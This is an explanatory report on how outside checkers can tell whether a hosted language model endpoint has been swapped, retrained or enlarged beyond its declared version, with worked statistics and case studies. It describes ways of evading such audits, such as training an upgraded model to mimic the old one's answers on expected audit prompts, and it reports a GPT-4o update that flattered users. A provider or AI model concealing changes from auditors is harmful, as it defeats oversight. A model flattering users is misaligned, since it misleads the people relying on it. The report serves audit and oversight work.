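# Checking That a Deployed AI Model Has Not Grown or Been Retrained Beyond Its Declared Version

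## What is declared about a model, and how a deployed one can depart from it

Most people who use a large language model have no copy of it, because it runs on a provider's computers. The provider states which model is answering, usually by a name such as GPT-4o. Auditors, regulators and customers rely on that statement, because a safety evaluation or certificate applies to one particular model and loses its value if the provider later runs a different one. Researchers have only recently begun to work out how an outsider could check that the declared model is still running and has not been replaced with a larger one or trained further.

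### What a model consists of

A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The model calculates the probabilities using numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets the weights, which are then stored in files that anyone with access can copy.

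The parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size. Providers already have to document it in the European Union, where Annex XII of the AI Act, on the European Commission's site, lists "the architecture and number of parameters". But the count depends on which parameters are included. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which hold many sub-networks but use only a few of them for each token. The Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters in total and uses 13 billion for any one token, according to NVIDIA's page for its own copy of the model (2026). NVIDIA gives 304 billion for a copy of the July 2026 release, although DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) describes the size as unchanged. The likely reason is an optional module that speeds up text generation, which brings the files to 304 billion, according to the news article *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier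 Again*. The technical report for the successor model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), lists 552 billion "backbone" parameters and another 196 billion in a memory component. A cap of 600 billion parameters would allow this model if only the backbone counted, but not if the memory component counted too.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. It changes the weights but normally not the number of them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual sequence, in which the company takes a pre-trained base model, trains it on examples of ideal responses, and then applies reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, these are scored using various signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The stages after pre-training are also called post-training.

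Quantization stores each weight at lower numerical precision. At 16 bits per weight, 284 billion weights fill 568 gigabytes; at 4 bits they fill 142. The quantized model has the same number of parameters and is cheaper to run, but its files differ from the original model's, and so, slightly, do its answers.

Users reach a hosted model through an endpoint, the network address at which the provider serves it. The serving configuration is everything between the endpoint and the weights that shapes an answer. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, include the system prompt (standing instructions that the provider places before the user's text), retrieval of outside documents, tools, misuse classifiers, sampling settings, serving software, hardware and the routing of requests among servers. Providers change these parts on their own schedules,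 often without changing the model's public name.

### Declared versions and declared classes

A provider can commit to deploying either a declared version or a declared class of model. A version is one exact model, identified by a name and date or by a hash of its weights. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. A class is any model within stated bounds, such as a maximum parameter count, a named base model or a ceiling on training compute.

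The hash is a much stricter commitment, but it is of little use to someone who can only send questions to an endpoint. The documentation form that accompanies the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which IBF Solutions reproduces, reflects this. It suggests a secure hash as evidence of a model's authenticity if the provider distributes the files, but only the endpoint's address if the model is a hosted service. The address identifies where the answers come from, but it doesn't commit the provider to particular weights.

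### Four departures

A deployed model can exceed its declaration in at least four ways, and DeepSeek's public change log contains examples of most of them. These examples don't imply deceit, because DeepSeek announced each change.

*A larger model behind the same name.* DeepSeek retired V4-Flash on 10 September 2026. It temporarily routed requests for `deepseek-v4-flash` to V4.1-Flash, a model with almost twice as many parameters, so that existing customers' software would keep working (DeepSeek, 2026). The parameter count, the hash and the answers all change in such a case.

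*The same-sized model, fine-tuned.* Six weeks earlier, on 31 July, DeepSeek had moved the same name from a preview to an official release. The architecture and size were unchanged, and DeepSeek said the model "was only re-post-trained". The company reported agent benchmark results far above those of the preview of the much larger V4-Pro. The hash and the answers changed but the parameter count did not, so a limit on size alone would have missed a jump in capability that customers would almost certainly notice. With the September rerouting, software written in April 2026 to call `deepseek-v4-flash` reached three different models in under five months.

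*Weights updated from the model's own output.* Reinforcement learning already trains a model on text it has written. A deployed model departs from its declared version if this training continues after the declaration, with the model's answers, or users' reactions to them, used to update its weights. Part of this is ordinary practice. One of the reward signals behind OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o came from ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. An outside checker would see the same signs as with fine-tuning (same parameter count, new hash, different answers), except that the change may arrive in many small steps. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) monitored live endpoints every hour and compared each window of 24 samples with the window next to it. This method is well suited to detecting sudden jumps, but a model that changed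 a little every day could pass each comparison and still end up far from where it began. A checker worried about gradual self-training therefore has to keep the original measurements and compare new ones against them.

A deployed system can perform better without any change to the model's weights if it gets a better scaffold, which is the code, tools and memory around a model that let it work as an agent. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash scores 36.8 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, when it works alone, and 63.9 when it can use tools. The weights are the same in both runs, so the parameter count and the hash are too. If the scaffold runs on the customer's side, the answers at the endpoint do not change either.

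The table sets these cases beside two ordinary events that a checker will also meet.

| What happened | Parameter count | Hash of the weights | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, same name | Changes | Changes | Change |
| Fine-tuning at the same size | Same | Changes | Change, sometimes very slightly |
| Training on the model's own output | Same | Changes with each update | Drift |
| Better scaffold | Same | Same | Same from the bare model; different from the whole system |
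| Quantization | Same | Changes | Change slightly |
| Fault in the serving software | Same | Same | Change, perhaps for some users only |

The table's columns show why no single measurement is enough. The parameter count detects only one of the four departures. The hash detects three, but it also flags a harmless change of file format. The model's answers can change in response to nearly everything, including faults unrelated to the weights. Whether a change violates a declaration also depends on the kind of declaration. A fine-tuned model no longer matches its declared version, but it can still belong to a class defined by size or base model, while a model given a better scaffold still satisfies both kinds of declaration.

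### Why a name is not enough

OpenAI's GPT-4o update is the best-known case of a model changing under a fixed name. By OpenAI's account, the rollout in ChatGPT began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt to soften the effect, and on Monday it began a return to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, people could have used the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with a revised prompt, and the old weights again, all under the name "GPT-4o". OpenAI had expected a subtle change and had not proactively announced it. By then the company had shipped five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. Its offline evaluations of the new version had generally looked good, which suggests that a standard set of tests may miss a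 change in behaviour.

A few months later Anthropic had the reverse problem. Its models' answers got worse, but the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes this to "infrastructure bugs alone" rather than to the models. From 5 August 2025, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. Two more faults began on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other, a compiler bug, could remove the most probable next token from consideration.

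Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their reports from normal feedback, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. Its evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The routing was also "sticky", so a user who landed on a wrong server tended to stay there. An outside checker with a single account might therefore have seen a badly altered model or a normal one, depending on which server it reached.

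A model's name may also fail to identify one specific model. According to DeepSeek's change log, its alias `deepseek-chat` pointed to eleven successive models between May 2024 and April 2026. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) tested `deepseek-chat` and `deepseek-reasoner` and reported that both names led to the same underlying model in two modes. Some providers offer more specific names, which help, but such a name is still only the provider's claim about which model is running. *Silent Updates* (2026), a survey of what providers disclose after deployment, reports that Anthropic documents fixed identifiers from its Claude 4.6 generation onwards. The survey found no documented mechanism at any provider by which an outsider could confirm that the model behind an endpoint is the one in the evaluation document.

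Ristea and Mavroudis define this problem in terms of resolution, written *r*, the process that leads from an identifier to an actual system configuration. An identifier *i* is stable over a context *C*, which may be a period of time, a set of countries or a population of users, if every observation within *C* resolves to the same configuration. Stability therefore depends on the identifier, the resolution and the context together, so a name may be stable over an afternoon but not a month, or within one country but not across two. A claim about a system is "bound" if its identifier is stable over the context in which people intend to use the claim, and "unbound" otherwise. An unbound claim may have been true of the system that someone tested, but nobody can now find out which system that was.

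Ristea and Mavroudis give the example of a regulator or independent auditor who tests a model before its release and certifies that it meets a safety standard. The public then uses the released model under the certified name. If the provider later alters the weights or filters but keeps the name, the certificate is no longer bound to the model in use, and this happens "without any declared change to the system". The auditor is not alerted and can only repeat the audit on a fixed schedule or treat every later use as possibly uncertified. The most specific label that Ristea and Mavroudis tested, a field that OpenAI attaches to responses, did not stay constant even for dated versions.

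Under this definition, a reference fails when a name resolves to more than one "materially different" configuration. The definition is useful, but it doesn't specify which differences are material, and someone has to decide. If every difference counted, every driver upgrade would void every audit. A declared class is one way of deciding. For example, if the commitment is only that the model stays below some size, the configuration may change weekly as long as the model stays below that size.

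### Two opposite uses of "fingerprint"

Researchers use the word "fingerprint" for two kinds of model-identifying measurement with opposite aims. A change-detecting fingerprint should change when anyone alters the model. In experiments by Chauvin and colleagues, one based on log-probabilities could detect a single step of fine-tuning. A lineage fingerprint should survive alteration, because its purpose is to show that one model descends from another, typically when a developer suspects copying. *SELF* (2025) computes a lineage fingerprint from the model's weights. In its experiments on the open model Llama2-7B, the fingerprint stayed close to the original even after fine-tuning intended to erase it had badly degraded the model.

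*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes both sorts of fingerprint. LLMPrint's fingerprints withstand quantization and fine-tuning, while ESF detects tampering. Confusing the two leads to errors. A successful lineage match is good evidence that an endpoint runs some descendant of the declared base model, which may be all that a declared class requires. It doesn't show that the weights are unchanged, because the method works by ignoring such changes. A failed match on a change-detecting fingerprint shows that something differs, but not whether the new model is unrelated to the old one or is the old one after an hour's extra training.

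### How often a check errs, and what a checker can see

A model's answers vary from one request to the next, so any check based on them is a statistical test. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) state this test in the standard form in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. Let θ₀ be the model's weights when the checker first measured it and θ₁ the weights now. The null hypothesis is that θ₀ = θ₁, and the alternative is that they differ. The false-alarm rate is the probability that the test reports a change when the weights are the same. The test's power is the probability that it reports a change when they differ.

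A checker can improve a test's false-alarm rate or its power by worsening the other, or improve both by using more queries. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a checker who tests one endpoint every hour runs 8,760 tests a year and should expect about 88 false alarms. Power means little unless one specifies the change, because a test may catch a different model almost every time but a light fine-tune almost never.

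What counts as a false alarm also depends on what is being tested. The 2025 log-probability study tests whether two endpoints produce the same distribution of answers, whatever the cause, so it is correct to flag a shift caused by a new graphics card. Flagging that shift would be a false alarm for an auditor checking whether the weights have changed.

Finally, what a checker can verify depends on access. With text access alone, the checker can only send prompts and read replies. Some endpoints also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its most likely next tokens. These carry much more information per request, since they show how probable the alternatives were as well as which token was chosen. Chauvin and colleagues found them at 164 (23%) of the 710 endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. A checker who has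 the weights can count the parameters and compute the hash directly, but this does not prove that the provider's servers have loaded the same file. Proving that requires evidence from the machines that run the model.

### Looking for a stronger model instead of a cheaper one

Most published tests were built to catch fraud in which a seller charges for an expensive model and serves a cheap one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) documents this practice among "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. One of them appeared to serve Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, under the name of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The two models score almost the same on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, when tested separately (42.9% and 44.6%). On the 2025 AIME mathematics contest, Qwen2.5-7B scores 3.3% and GPT-4o-mini scores 14.4%.

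An auditor who fears that a model has outgrown its declaration is looking for a swap to a stronger model, a case the literature mostly sets aside. *KBF* (2026), a method that asks factual questions at the edge of what the declared model knows, leaves upgrades out of its threat model because they "may lack an economic incentive", but its experiments included them. The method caught all 155 of the other substitutions and 72 of the 85 upgrades. Upgrades are harder to detect because a stronger model can reproduce many of the weaker one's correct answers, whereas a weaker model fails on facts that the stronger one knows. When the questions were fitted to the large Qwen3.5-397B, the smaller Qwen3.5-27B disagreed on 46% of them and was caught. When they were fitted to the smaller model, the larger one disagreed on only 15% and passed.

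These results should therefore carry over unevenly to upgrades. Tests of whether two distributions of answers are identical can detect a change in either direction, and there is no particular reason to expect a larger model to reproduce a smaller one's exact probabilities. These tests' published detection rates are a fair first guess for upgrades. Tests that rely on the substituted model making mistakes will do worse, and a benchmark with a pass mark is useless here because a stronger model passes it more easily.

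Providers can gain from replacing a declared model with a stronger one, which weakens the economic argument for ignoring upgrades. That argument assumes that the stronger model costs more to run, and *KBF* defines an upgrade that way. But when DeepSeek moved its customers to the larger V4.1-Flash, it also cut prices, because the new design let it serve more users at lower cost. Providers also like to retire old models so that they have fewer to maintain. And once a certificate or legal limit applies to a declared model, a provider can gain by keeping the old name on a new system to avoid a new audit.

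The party with a motive to deceive also differs. A reseller passing off a small model as a large one has no access to the large model's weights and cannot make the small one know more than it does. A developer hiding an upgrade owns both models, so it can record the old model's answers and train the new one to answer similarly on the questions it expects an auditor to ask. Ristea and Mavroudis call this an adversarial concealed update. *KBF*'s 72 detections out of 85 came from stronger models that nobody had trained to pass as weaker ones.

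## The view that testing a model's answers is enough

Researchers who favour outside testing rely on the fact that it is much easier to train an upgraded model to repeat the old model's answers to expected questions than to make it match the old model's probabilities for every possible answer to questions the developer has not seen. Anyone can estimate these probabilities without the provider's help by sending the same prompt repeatedly.

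Supporters of this view also point out that training a model in one subject affects its answers in others. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples of computer code, then asked the old and new versions to continue Wikipedia passages unrelated to programming. After one pass through the code (42 training steps), their test could tell the two versions apart more than half the time. If this holds generally, a checker does not have to guess what the provider has changed.

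Outside testing is also practical, because the provider does not have to agree to it or reveal any secrets, and the cheapest methods cost so little that a checker can repeat them every hour. It measures what customers receive. Chauvin and colleagues argue in their log-probability study that any systematic change in a model's output can matter to the people who depend on the model, so providers should disclose such changes whatever the cause.

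### The hypothesis test

Let P(y | x) be the probability that the reference model gives answer y to prompt x, and let Q(y | x) be the probability that the endpoint gives that answer today. The null hypothesis is that P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt in the test, and the alternative is that they differ for at least one. The test compares these probabilities instead of the weights, which an outsider cannot examine directly.

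The reference can be a copy of the weights that the checker runs, another endpoint that the checker trusts, or a record of the same endpoint's earlier answers. A customer who suspects a reseller can compare the reseller's answers with those from the developer's own endpoint. Someone who suspects the developer needs either the weights or a record from when the developer declared the version.

Two samples of answers from one unchanged model will differ a little by chance. To find out how much, the checker can use a permutation test. The checker measures the distance between the reference answers and today's answers, then pools them all, splits the pool at random into two groups and measures the distance between those groups. After many random splits, the p-value is the share of splits that gave a distance at least as large as the original distance. The checker reports a change if the p-value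 falls below a threshold chosen beforehand, such as 0.05, which is the test's false-alarm rate.

The methods below differ mainly in how they measure the distance, and in what the checker needs to see in order to do so.

### Comparing samples of text

Gao and colleagues need only text from the endpoint and from the reference. They collect several completions of each prompt from both, and ask whether completions from different sources resemble each other as much as completions from the same source do. They measure resemblance with a function called a kernel, which counts the positions at which two completions have the same token:

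k(y, y′) = Σᵢ 1{yᵢ = y′ᵢ}

Here 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The distance between the two sources is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two independent completions from the reference, z and z′ are two from the endpoint, and E denotes an average. The checker calculates the formula for each prompt and averages the results.

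For example, suppose a prompt has two possible one-word answers. The reference model gives each of them half the time, while the endpoint gives the first one 90% of the time. Two reference answers agree with probability 0.5, two endpoint answers agree with probability 0.82, and a reference answer agrees with an endpoint answer with probability 0.5. The MMD is therefore 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32. If the endpoint also split its answers evenly, all three probabilities would be 0.5 and the MMD would be zero.

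This kernel is crude, and some pairs of different distributions have an MMD of zero under it. But a stricter kernel that counted only identical completions would find almost no matches in a small sample of long texts. With 25 prompts, ten completions of each and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the crude kernel detected quantized and watermarked versions of five open models with a median power of 77.4%. (A watermark is a slight bias in the choice of tokens that lets a provider recognise its own text later.)

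Gao and colleagues ran another experiment that is more relevant to hidden upgrades. They compared whole models with one another, using characters instead of tokens because different models divide text into tokens differently. The test always detected a swap between models from different families. When the reference was Llama-3.1 8B and the endpoint served Llama-3.1 70B, its power was only 75%, so a model with almost nine times as many parameters would have passed one test in four. More samples would help, but such swaps are harder to detect because models from the same family write more alike than models of the same size do. The most natural upgrade, a developer's own larger model, is therefore among the hardest to detect this way.

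In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints at nine companies, spending no more than a dollar on each audit. Each endpoint offered one of four Llama models whose weights Meta had published. The researchers flagged the 11 endpoints whose answers differed from those of the published weights at both full and 16-bit precision. These included all four of Perplexity's endpoints and three of Amazon's four, but none at Azure, Deepinfra or Together. (The paper discloses that one of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together.) The answers from Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's version about as much as the answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

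### Hiding the test among ordinary queries

A provider can easily notice ten copies of an odd prompt sent in quick succession, and a dishonest one could answer them with the genuine model while serving a different model to everyone else. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test designed to avoid this. It sends each prompt only once and takes its prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. However, the checker needs a working copy of the declared model.

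For each prompt, the checker collects one response from the endpoint and 100 from the local copy. At each position in a response, the local model ranks all possible tokens from most to least probable. The response's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, so a response with many unlikely tokens gets a high score. The checker then calculates r, the share of the 100 local responses that score lower than the endpoint's response, and breaks ties at random.

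If the endpoint runs the declared model, its response is simply one more draw from the same distribution, and r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Over many prompts the values of r should therefore be evenly spread. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they are from that:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

Here n is the number of prompts, r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value, and (2i − 1)/(2n) is where that value would lie if the values were evenly spaced. A large ω² means the endpoint's responses are too typical, too surprising or too uniform to come from the declared model.

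Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests answered by the substitute from none to all, and averaged the test's power over that range. With 100 prompts, the average was between 0.39 and 0.64 for three models quantized to 4 bits, but at most 0.13 for 8-bit versions. It was 0.86 to 0.90 for hidden system prompts intended to remove a model's safeguards, even though these don't change the weights. The test also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data.

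The choice of distance mattered a lot in one of their live comparisons. The MMD test flagged Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's inference service in every trial, while the rank-based test flagged it in 19% of trials. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each response, which shifted every character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, the MMD test flagged the endpoint in 21% of trials.

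The rank-based test requires a local copy of the declared weights, so it suits models whose weights are public. A regulator could use it on a closed model if the developer deposited a copy, but ordinary customers could not.

### Tracking log probabilities

The method of Chauvin and colleagues uses the log probabilities that some endpoints return with each token. They send the single letter "x", request one token of output, and record the log probabilities of the top 5 to 20 candidates. The choice of prompt hardly matters. In their experiments, a 33-token prompt improved detection by only about one percentage point over the single letter.

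These numbers fluctuate even when nobody has changed the model, because servers process requests in batches and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic. The checker therefore repeats the request N times in each of two periods and averages the log probability of each token over the N repetitions. The test statistic is the average gap between the two sets of averages:

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ⁽¹⁾ − āᵢ⁽²⁾|

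Here n is the number of distinct tokens that appeared in any response, and āᵢ⁽¹⁾ and āᵢ⁽²⁾ are the average log probabilities of token i in the first and second periods. If a token is missing from one response's list of top candidates, it gets the lowest log probability on that list, since its true value cannot be higher. A permutation test turns S into a p-value.

To measure how small a change the method can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. It produces 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it, adding random noise to its weights, or removing some of them. The alterations range from drastic to tiny, and the lightest fine-tuning is one training step on one conversation. The researchers applied TinyChange to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

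Each method's AUC is the probability that its test statistic is higher for a changed model than for an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The new method, log-probability tracking, had an overall AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the MMD test and 0.878 for a test that compared the models' accuracy on 100 algebra questions. The uncertainty ranges for log-probability tracking and the algebra test overlap considerably, so the new method's clearest advantage over the algebra test is its price. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, checking an endpoint every hour for a year would cost $0.14 with log probabilities, $146 with the MMD test and $332 with the algebra questions.

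All the methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a common and efficient kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. One LoRA step moved the smallest model's weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning. These results probably overstate how hard LoRA is to detect in practice. TinyChange uses a learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) of one millionth, while the LoRA fine-tuning that Zhu and colleagues detected within one pass used a rate 100 times as high. A developer who wanted to make a model noticeably more capable would have to move the weights much further than TinyChange's hardest cases do.

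Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 live endpoints at ten providers for more than four months. They reported a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. This filter was much coarser than the benchmark's. An S of 1.0 means that log probabilities moved by one unit on average, and a one-unit move raises or lowers a probability by a factor of about 2.7. They still found 37 suspected changes, across 29 endpoints and seven providers. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, which customers might expect to stay the same. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

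The researchers could not establish what had happened in these cases. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

A provider that offers log probabilities can still make this method unavailable, intentionally or not. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token requests there.

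### Border inputs

In their 2026 paper, Chauvin and colleagues found a way to get similar sensitivity from text alone. It depends on temperature, a sampling setting that controls how strongly the software favours the most probable tokens. A model gives each possible token i a raw score zᵢ, called a logit, and the software converts the logits into probabilities at temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

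If only two tokens are in contention, the ratio of their probabilities is exp(Δ/T), where Δ is the gap between their logits. Dividing by a small T greatly magnifies a small gap. Suppose that two tokens are exactly tied, and that a light fine-tune then raises one of them by 0.01:

| Temperature | Before (gap 0) | After (gap 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% / 50% | 50.25% / 49.75% |
| 0.1 | 50% / 50% | 52.5% / 47.5% |
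| 0.01 | 50% / 50% | 73.1% / 26.9% |
| 0.001 | 50% / 50% | 99.995% / 0.005% |

At temperature 1, a checker would need roughly 300,000 requests to detect this shift reliably. At temperature 0.001, ten requests are enough, because the shifted model gives the same token every time, while a model with tied tokens would give the same one ten times in a row only about once in 500 attempts.

Low temperature helps only if the tokens start out nearly tied. If one token leads by 1.0 and the fine-tune reduces the lead to 0.99, the model gives the same answer before and after at temperature 0.001, and the checker learns nothing. Chauvin and colleagues call a prompt that produces a tie a border input. They prove that the contrast is as sharp as the example suggests. For a small change to the weights in direction h, the difficulty of detecting it depends on a signal-to-noise ratio:

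SNR² = (1/T²) hᵀ(JᵀΣJ)h

The matrix J describes how strongly the logits respond to the weights, and Σ describes how much the sampled token varies. As T falls towards zero, 1/T² grows without limit. If there is a single leading token, Σ shrinks towards zero faster than 1/T² grows, so the ratio goes to zero. If two or more tokens are tied for the lead, Σ stays above zero and the ratio grows without limit for almost every direction h.

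Exact ties between real numbers should almost never happen, but computers store logits at limited precision, so close values can round to the same number. Batching also changes the logits slightly between requests, so either of two nearly tied tokens can have the higher value. This makes border inputs easy to find. The checker sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. For most of the commercial endpoints, finding one took fewer than 1,500 requests.

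The checker then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a reference, and later collects three new answers to each. When two answers are equally likely, three draws all agree a quarter of the time, so using only one input would cause many false alarms. The checker compares the old and new answer frequencies for each input and averages the difference over all five. On an extended TinyChange with nine models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year per endpoint. The best competing method that used only text reached 0.61 at the same cost. For a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, the border-input method's AUC was 0.87.

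This method always compares against the original reference, so a tie that has broken gradually still shows as broken. It can therefore also catch slow drift that the hourly log-probability monitor could miss.

Chauvin and colleagues searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, which served 78 models from 34 providers. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts, and on 76% after 2,000. The figure rose to 78% when they included models that would answer only after some visible reasoning. They searched only inexpensive endpoints, so the results are weak evidence about the most expensive flagship models. They could not use two endpoints on Amazon's Bedrock service because these hid the model's reasoning, including the first token.

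In an earlier trial, the researchers monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. A public record confirms one of them. On 29 January 2026, the provider Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has about twice as many parameters. This is the clearest case so far of an outside test detecting that a deployed service had put a larger model behind an old name, although Together AI had announced the switch.

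### One-word answers to trivial questions

Border inputs are specific to each model, and a checker may have to find new ones after every change. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) used the same questions for every model. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, a language model gives some numbers much more often than others. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, and GPT-4o mainly answered 42, 37 or 57.

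Bruckner gave 165 models ten such requests, for numbers, letters, colours, animals, cities and the like, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, making 40 combinations of task and language. Most models answered each combination 30 times at temperature 1. The census took about 326,000 requests and cost $34.44, or 21 cents per model.

To compare two sets of answers, Bruckner used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions p and q with average m = (p + q)/2, it is

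JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

The divergence equals 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. Bruckner split each model's answers into two halves and averaged the divergence over the 40 combinations. The median divergence was 0.14 between two halves from the same model and 0.46 between halves from different models.

A checker who accepts a model's claimed identity when the divergence is below a cutoff will sometimes reject an honest claim and sometimes accept a false one. The equal error rate is the error rate at the cutoff where both mistakes are equally common. It was 7.3% with all 40 combinations, 10.6% with eight of them (about 120 requests), and 23.3% with one.

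An error rate of 7.3% is good for a spot check that costs a few cents, but a checker who ran it weekly on an endpoint serving the declared model would expect almost four false alarms a year. The figure also counts every pair of models equally, and most pairs are unrelated. Closely related models tend to give similar answers, so the error rate is probably higher when a developer upgrades its own model. Bruckner also had to exclude models that always reason before answering, including many of the strongest current ones, because their first visible word comes after hidden reasoning of unknown length.

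Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, brought the idea to newer models, with reasoning switched off or set to its lowest level. They ask five multiple-choice questions 50 times each and compare the counts with a stored reference of 1,000 answers per question. Each question gets its own p-value from a standard chi-squared test, and a formula called the Cauchy combination merges the five:

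T = (1/5) Σⱼ tan[π(½ − pⱼ)]

The formula gives great weight to a single strong result. If one question has a p-value of 0.001 and the other four have 0.5, which is no evidence, the combined p-value is about 0.005. This is useful because two models may answer four of the questions alike and differ only on the fifth.

Miao and colleagues substituted each of 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5, for every other, so the 240 pairings cover upgrades as well as downgrades. When the endpoint served the declared model, the average p-value was between about 0.5 and 0.6. For most substitutions, including those within a single family, it was between 0.0001 and 0.001, and for the pair hardest to tell apart it was about 0.005. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models with reported costs. However, the researchers tested only complete swaps between released models,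 not a lightly fine-tuned version of the declared model.

### What a detected change leaves open

None of these tests identifies what caused an alarm. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends an endpoint 800 short requests every few hours and compares the answers with a baseline. In controlled trials, the researchers changed the model family, the model version, the precision of the weights and the serving software, one at a time. The monitor reported a change at the next measurement in every case. In December 2025 it also reported a change at the provider Parasail. An auditor could have mistaken this for retraining, but the company confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had moved the model to a different hardware supplier.

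Honest providers also differ in their settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) calibrated the MMD and rank-based tests to tolerate many legitimate configurations, and the tests then lost all power to detect a 10% substitution.

A checker can sometimes also identify the new model. Miao and colleagues do this by finding which of several known models best explains the answers. In simulations with ten answers to each question, they chose correctly 99.9% of the time, but the true substitute was always among the candidates. A developer that secretly upgrades its own model may be running weights it has never released, and a checker using this method would then misidentify the new model as the closest known one.

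The size of a change also does not show whether the model became more capable. The MMD, the log-probability statistic S and the Jensen–Shannon divergence stay the same when the reference and the endpoint are swapped, so replacing a weak model with a strong one gives the same reading as the reverse. Gao and colleagues found that the MMD between pairs of endpoints was moderately related (R² of about 0.39) to the difference in their scores on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. But they had to use the absolute difference, which does not show which endpoint did better. A border input can reveal even a single training step that no customer would notice. When the border inputs at Together AI changed, the company's changelog, not the answers, showed that the new model was larger.

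## The view that a model's size can be measured from outside

Comparing an endpoint's answers with a reference can show that the model has changed, but not whether it has grown. Some researchers therefore try to measure the model's size directly. An auditor who could do this would compare the result with the declared parameter count and would need no record of earlier answers. Small fine-tunes that a size limit allows would also not raise an alarm.

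The case for this view is that a model's size affects its outputs and speed in ways that a provider cannot easily remove. A model's width limits the patterns its output scores can form, more layers make it slower to read a long input, and more weights let it store more facts. Each of these gives a rough estimate of size, so an auditor needs to know how much the model would have to grow before the estimate moved outside its margin of error.

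### Width and rank

Before a language model scores the possible next tokens, it condenses what it has read into a list of d numbers, called the hidden vector h. The number d is the hidden dimension, or width, of the model. The last step multiplies h by a fixed matrix W, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary:

z = Wh

The result, z, is the list of logits. A typical vocabulary has between 50,000 and 250,000 tokens, while d is at most a few thousand in most small and medium-sized models. The long list of logits therefore depends on a much shorter list of numbers.

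Suppose d is 2 and the four tokens have rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1) in W. A first prompt gives h = (1, 2) and the scores (1, 2, 3, 0). A second gives h = (3, 1) and the scores (3, 1, 4, 5). The hidden vector of any third prompt is a weighted sum of the first two, so its scores are the first two lists added with the same weights. For example, h = (4, 3) is the sum of the first two vectors, and its scores, (4, 3, 7, 5), are the sum of the first two lists.

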